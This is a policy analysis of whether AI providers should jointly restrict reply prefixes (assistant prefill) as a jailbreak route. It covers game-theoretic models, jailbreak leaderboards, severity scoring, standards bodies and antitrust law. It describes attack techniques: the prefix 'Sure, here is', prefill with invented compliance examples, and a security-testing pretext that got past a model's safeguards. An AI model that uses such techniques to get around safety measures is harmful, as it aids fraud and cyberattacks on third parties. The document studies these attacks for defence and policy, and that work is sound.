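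Liability lowers both payoffs for allowing prefixes. If a provider in the prisoner's dilemma expects legal costs of L from allowing them, its payoffs become (4, 0, 5 − L, 2 − L), and restricting pays when

p > 2 − L

If the legal risk L is below 1, a provider is always better off not restricting. If L is 1.5, the game is a stag hunt, in which a provider is better off restricting if the other is more likely than not to restrict. If L is above 2, a provider is always better off restricting. A moderate legal risk therefore makes cooperation possible, even if it isn't large enough to make restricting the better choice regardless of what the other provider does.

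Market pressure to restrict prefixes is weaker than the pressure for most kinds of product safety. Car buyers care about brakes because they will be in the car. API customers lose a feature when a provider removes prefixes, while the victims of fraud or a cyberattack are mostly strangers who had no say in which model the attacker used. Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in preventing harm to third parties for this reason. They add that customers usually can't judge how safe an AI system is, which also limits the damage an unsafe system does to a company's reputation.

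Publicity and government action can increase the pressure on providers to address jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* contrasts two Anthropic programmes for people who find jailbreaks. The programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is tightly restricted. The programme for cyberattacks using Claude Fable 5 is open to anyone, requires no confidentiality agreement and lets people publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The article attributes the difference more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk, because Anthropic set up the open programme after the US government's order against Fable 5.

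According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, that order kept the model off the market for three weeks, after Amazon found that it could get past the safeguards by presenting a security-testing exercise as a request to fix code. Anthropic was penalised even though the method didn't involve a prefix and weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes. A company with one of the most capable models might conclude that it will be penalised for a jailbreak whatever its rivals allow, so restricting prefixes becomes more attractive even if it has to act alone. A company with a less capable model has less reason to expect a penalty regardless of what its rivals do.

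Askell and colleagues were most concerned about a race in which careful testing delays a product and a less careful rival releases first. This matters little for a ban on prefixes, because rejecting a type of request takes almost no development time. The main drawbacks of a ban are lost customers and broken programs.

### What the companies' choices suggest

OpenAI disabled prefixes while Anthropic was still advertising them as a special ability of Claude. This is hard to reconcile with a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which OpenAI would have done better by allowing them too. A stag hunt could explain it only if OpenAI had thought Anthropic would probably follow, and nothing Anthropic was publishing at the time suggested that it would. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI expected to benefit from disabling prefixes regardless of what Anthropic did. Sanders's remark that customers love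 the feature suggests that the ban had a downside, but OpenAI seems to have thought the ban worthwhile even if it acted alone.

Anthropic withdrew the feature about eleven months after Sanders's proposal, but there is little evidence that the proposal influenced the decision. People at Anthropic probably knew of the idea, since one of them had started the thread, but the company continued to promote the feature that July. Anthropic did not mention Sanders, OpenAI or an industry norm in either of its later explanations for the withdrawal.

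OpenAI's example doesn't explain the timing either. OpenAI's chat models already lacked support for reply prefixes in October 2024, more than a year before Anthropic withdrew it. In between, Anthropic's models came to need prefixes less, and the company came to regard them as a significant route to misuse. These developments changed Anthropic's own incentives rather than how far it trusted a competitor.

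Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder between close competitors, because each has more to gain when the other holds back. OpenAI and Anthropic are close competitors, yet both restrict developers' control over reply prefixes. This suggests that offering this control was never very important to the competition between them.

Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI still let developers set reply prefixes. They may fear losing customers, or they may think the feature does more good than harm. They would offer prefixes in a prisoner's dilemma, in a stag hunt where they expect others to allow them, or if they prefer that every provider allow them, so their behaviour doesn't show which case applies. A statement from any of them that it would restrict prefixes if the rest did would be evidence of a stag hunt, but none of their guides to the feature contains one.

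Sanders's second claim has not come true for prefixes so far. Four companies have kept the feature, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has restored it in response. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic's ban is less than a year old. Sanders also warned about less safe configurations in general, so competition might have weakened some other safeguard instead. Still, the companies seem more likely to have different incentives than to be waiting for each other to act. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to need no agreement to keep restricting prefixes. Coordination would have to change what the other four do, and the value of that depends on how much their models help attackers.

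### Attackers can switch models

A provider that bans prefixes may only send attackers to other providers. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models to see how much their safeguards differ. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It also estimates how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find one. The table combines those estimates with the counts in the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

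| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The researchers made combinations from a list of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model and 500 expert-guided ones. Random search alone found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini.

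Both models that withstood the attacks come from companies that reject prefixes, but this is weak evidence that rejecting prefixes protected them. FAR.AI credits the most robust safeguards to more than a year of investment in layered defences. The result does suggest more generally that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. FAR.AI describes a race over whether the attacker first finds a weak model, gives up, or attracts the attention of security staff. The safety of the whole group of models therefore depends heavily on the least protected capable one.

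A small example with invented figures shows when a holdout matters. Suppose an attacker picks the model with the highest expected value, which is the value of its answer multiplied by the chance of getting one.

| Model | Value of an answer | Chance, prefixes allowed | Chance, prefixes banned | Expected value, allowed | Expected value, banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
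| B | 9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

If all three models allow prefixes, the attacker uses A and can expect 5.0. If A's provider bans them, A becomes five times harder to exploit, but the attacker moves to B and loses only 0.5. If B's provider also bans them, the attacker moves to C and can expect 3.6. A ban on C as well would reduce this only to 3.2, because other jailbreaks work on C even without prefixes.

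A holdout is therefore most harmful if its model is very capable and prefixes greatly change what it will answer. B is the important holdout here, even though prefixes work more often on C. A good safety classifier would change that. If B's provider kept prefixes but used a classifier that held the attacker's chance of success to 0.1, B would be worth 0.9 to the attacker with or without a ban. Anthropic took roughly this approach to weapons of mass destruction in 2025, relying on its classifiers while still accepting prefixes.

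In the example, banning prefixes on B achieves nothing while A allows them, because the attacker was using A. Once they are banned on A, banning them on B as well lowers the attacker's expected value by 0.9. A provider that wants to reduce total harm, and not only the harm its own model causes, therefore has more reason to restrict prefixes when its rivals already do. This is the strongest argument that some providers are in a stag hunt, though it assumes that attackers know which models are weakest and can switch easily.

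Open-weight models limit what any agreement can achieve, because nobody can remove prefixes from them. In the example, if C is an open-weight model, the attacker can always expect 3.6. The other providers can then protect at most the gap between A and C, which shrinks as open models improve. If open models took six months to match B, banning prefixes on B would protect each new capability for about six months. For some tasks there may be no gap, since Kimi K2.7 could already find the security holes that led to Fable 5's withdrawal.

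### Published policies and common standards

The simplest way to coordinate is for each company to publish its policy and the reason for it. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation often depends on companies knowing that they share a concern. In a stag hunt, a clear public rule could raise p, the probability a company assigns to others cooperating, without any negotiation. Disclosure is currently poor. OpenAI's policy is known mainly from its employees' comments, and Google and xAI do not document one, so a company deciding whether to restrict prefixes cannot easily find out what its largest competitors do.

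A norm could require models to withstand prefix attacks instead of forbidding reply prefixes. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard, lists attacks that a leading model should withstand and relies only on defences that other developers already use. If such a standard covered prefix attacks, one provider could meet it by rejecting prefixes and another by training its models and adding classifiers, so Mistral could keep a feature it values. A simple ban would be easier to check, but it would take the feature from providers that had already made it safe and leave full-turn prefill available to attackers.

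The largest companies are also considering an organisation that could set such standards. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) describes it as self-regulatory. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the companies had first wanted federal oversight, and their reported plan is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokerage firms under a government agency's supervision.

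That supervision may matter a lot. Askell and colleagues compare two industries that tried to regulate themselves. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator monitors the institute's work and can impose penalties. An AI standards body without such backing could persuade companies that already want to restrict prefixes, but it would have little power over the rest. The three companies behind the plan do not include any of the four that document a way to use prefixes.

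### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

Companies that disagree about how dangerous prefixes are will struggle to agree on a rule, and a common scale could help. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of software flaws. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

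Each jailbreak gets four scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as much as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a large budget, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

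The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result.

The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so prefixes that produce fraud, harassment or help with biological weapons would need another scale. It should cover prefixes used for cyberattacks, since the scores depend on what a jailbreak achieves and how easy it is to use, not on the technique. But neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari, in *Explained*, mentions reply prefixes. Kumari's general list of jailbreaks does include filling a conversation with invented examples of an assistant complying, which is a use of full-turn prefill.

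A prefix attack would probably score high on three of the four measures. The prefix "Sure, here is" takes no effort to find, a novice with API access can use it, and it can begin replies to many kinds of request. The score on the fourth measure, capability gain, would depend on the model. A prefix that worked every time could score 3 on a leading model that no alternative matches, but 0 on an old or weak model, because an attacker could get equally good help elsewhere.

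This moving baseline fits the weakest-link argument. But if one provider's leading model starts giving dangerous help to anyone who uses a prefix, that help becomes part of what attackers can already get. A later jailbreak that gets the same help from a stricter rival's model would then score lower, and the rival would have less reason to fix it quickly. Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense when a security team has to decide which flaw to fix first. If the scores were used to judge companies, though, a holdout could lower the standard for everyone, which is close to the process Sanders feared. Tom's Hardware notes that the scale Anthropic proposed earlier also uses a moving baseline.

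Public comparisons avoid this problem if they rate each model's defences separately. FAR.AI's leaderboard does this by estimating a cost for each model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes another comparison, by the startup Gray Swan, whose co-founder Zico Kolter hopes it will start a "race to the top" on safety. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including one for malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads. On that benchmark, within 15 attempts, attackers compromised the best model 2.3% of the time and the worst 94.3% of the time.

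Rankings like these can make a company's reputation depend more on its safeguards, but they would be more informative about prefixes if testers attacked each model with and without them. A provider whose model was much easier to jailbreak with prefixes would then face particular pressure to restrict them, while one whose results barely changed would have little reason to ban the feature.

### Regulation

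A law could change the payoffs directly by prohibiting providers from neglecting safety or fining those that do. A fine works like L in the earlier calculation. A regulator with an ordinary API account could check compliance with a ban on prefixes in minutes, whereas checking compliance with most safety rules requires access to a company's internal records.

But a law could not remove prefixes from open-weight models that people run themselves, and several of the companies that offer the feature are outside the United States. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules may lead governments to compete for them by offering lighter regulation. A law that named one technique could also become outdated as attackers moved to others, while still restricting developers.

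FAR.AI suggests a milder approach, in which governments require its minimal standard for the systems they buy. This would reward companies for resisting attacks and let them choose how, but a company that sold nothing to governments could ignore it.

### Antitrust limits

In the United States, competitors who agree on what not to sell may violate the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts could treat deals among competitors to slow AI development as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing laws that protect joint research would only partly protect such deals.

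Subscribers to AI services are already suing over a broader form of cooperation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four subscribers seeking to represent subscribers nationwide sued the companies, alleging that an illegal agreement had made their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

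The same distinction would apply to prefixes. OpenAI and Anthropic each removed a feature from their own products for their own stated reasons, which is the kind of decision the plaintiffs accept. A deal to keep it off would be riskier, because developers value the feature and would have fewer places to get it. The companies could argue that the deal prevented harm and affected only a small part of their service, but they would need to show that removal works, and the evidence on marginal harm is limited.

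Public statements can also create legal risk. The plaintiffs rely largely on an essay and the replies to it. Sanders's proposal was a personal opinion, and there is no sign that it led to an agreement. Even so, a company's lawyers might now prefer its staff to argue that prefixes are dangerous without proposing what all its rivals should do.

Current and former antitrust officials have mostly been sceptical that AI companies need a special exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competition. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's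 *AI & Antitrust* (2026) raises the question of whether companies need clearer guidance from the agencies even if the law already allows such cooperation.

Companies currently have little guidance on collaborating with competitors. The agencies last issued guidelines in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. By July 2026, they had asked for comments on a replacement but had not issued one. The commentary also warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether its competitors can meet it. If OpenAI and Anthropic wrote a standard forbidding reply prefixes, they would not have to change anything, since they have already withdrawn the feature, but Mistral and Moonshot AI would have to drop something they sell.

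Sharing technical information carries less antitrust risk. In 2014, the US agencies stated that companies could generally exchange details of cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to block it, without raising antitrust concerns. The Mondaq article calls this a useful model for AI safety, but says that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate on what their models can do or when to release them. By analogy, providers could probably tell each other which prefixes work as jailbreaks, how often attackers use them and which defences stop them. Each provider would then have to decide for itself whether to keep the feature. A group that wanted to go further could use the Justice Department's business-review process to ask whether the department would object to its plan.
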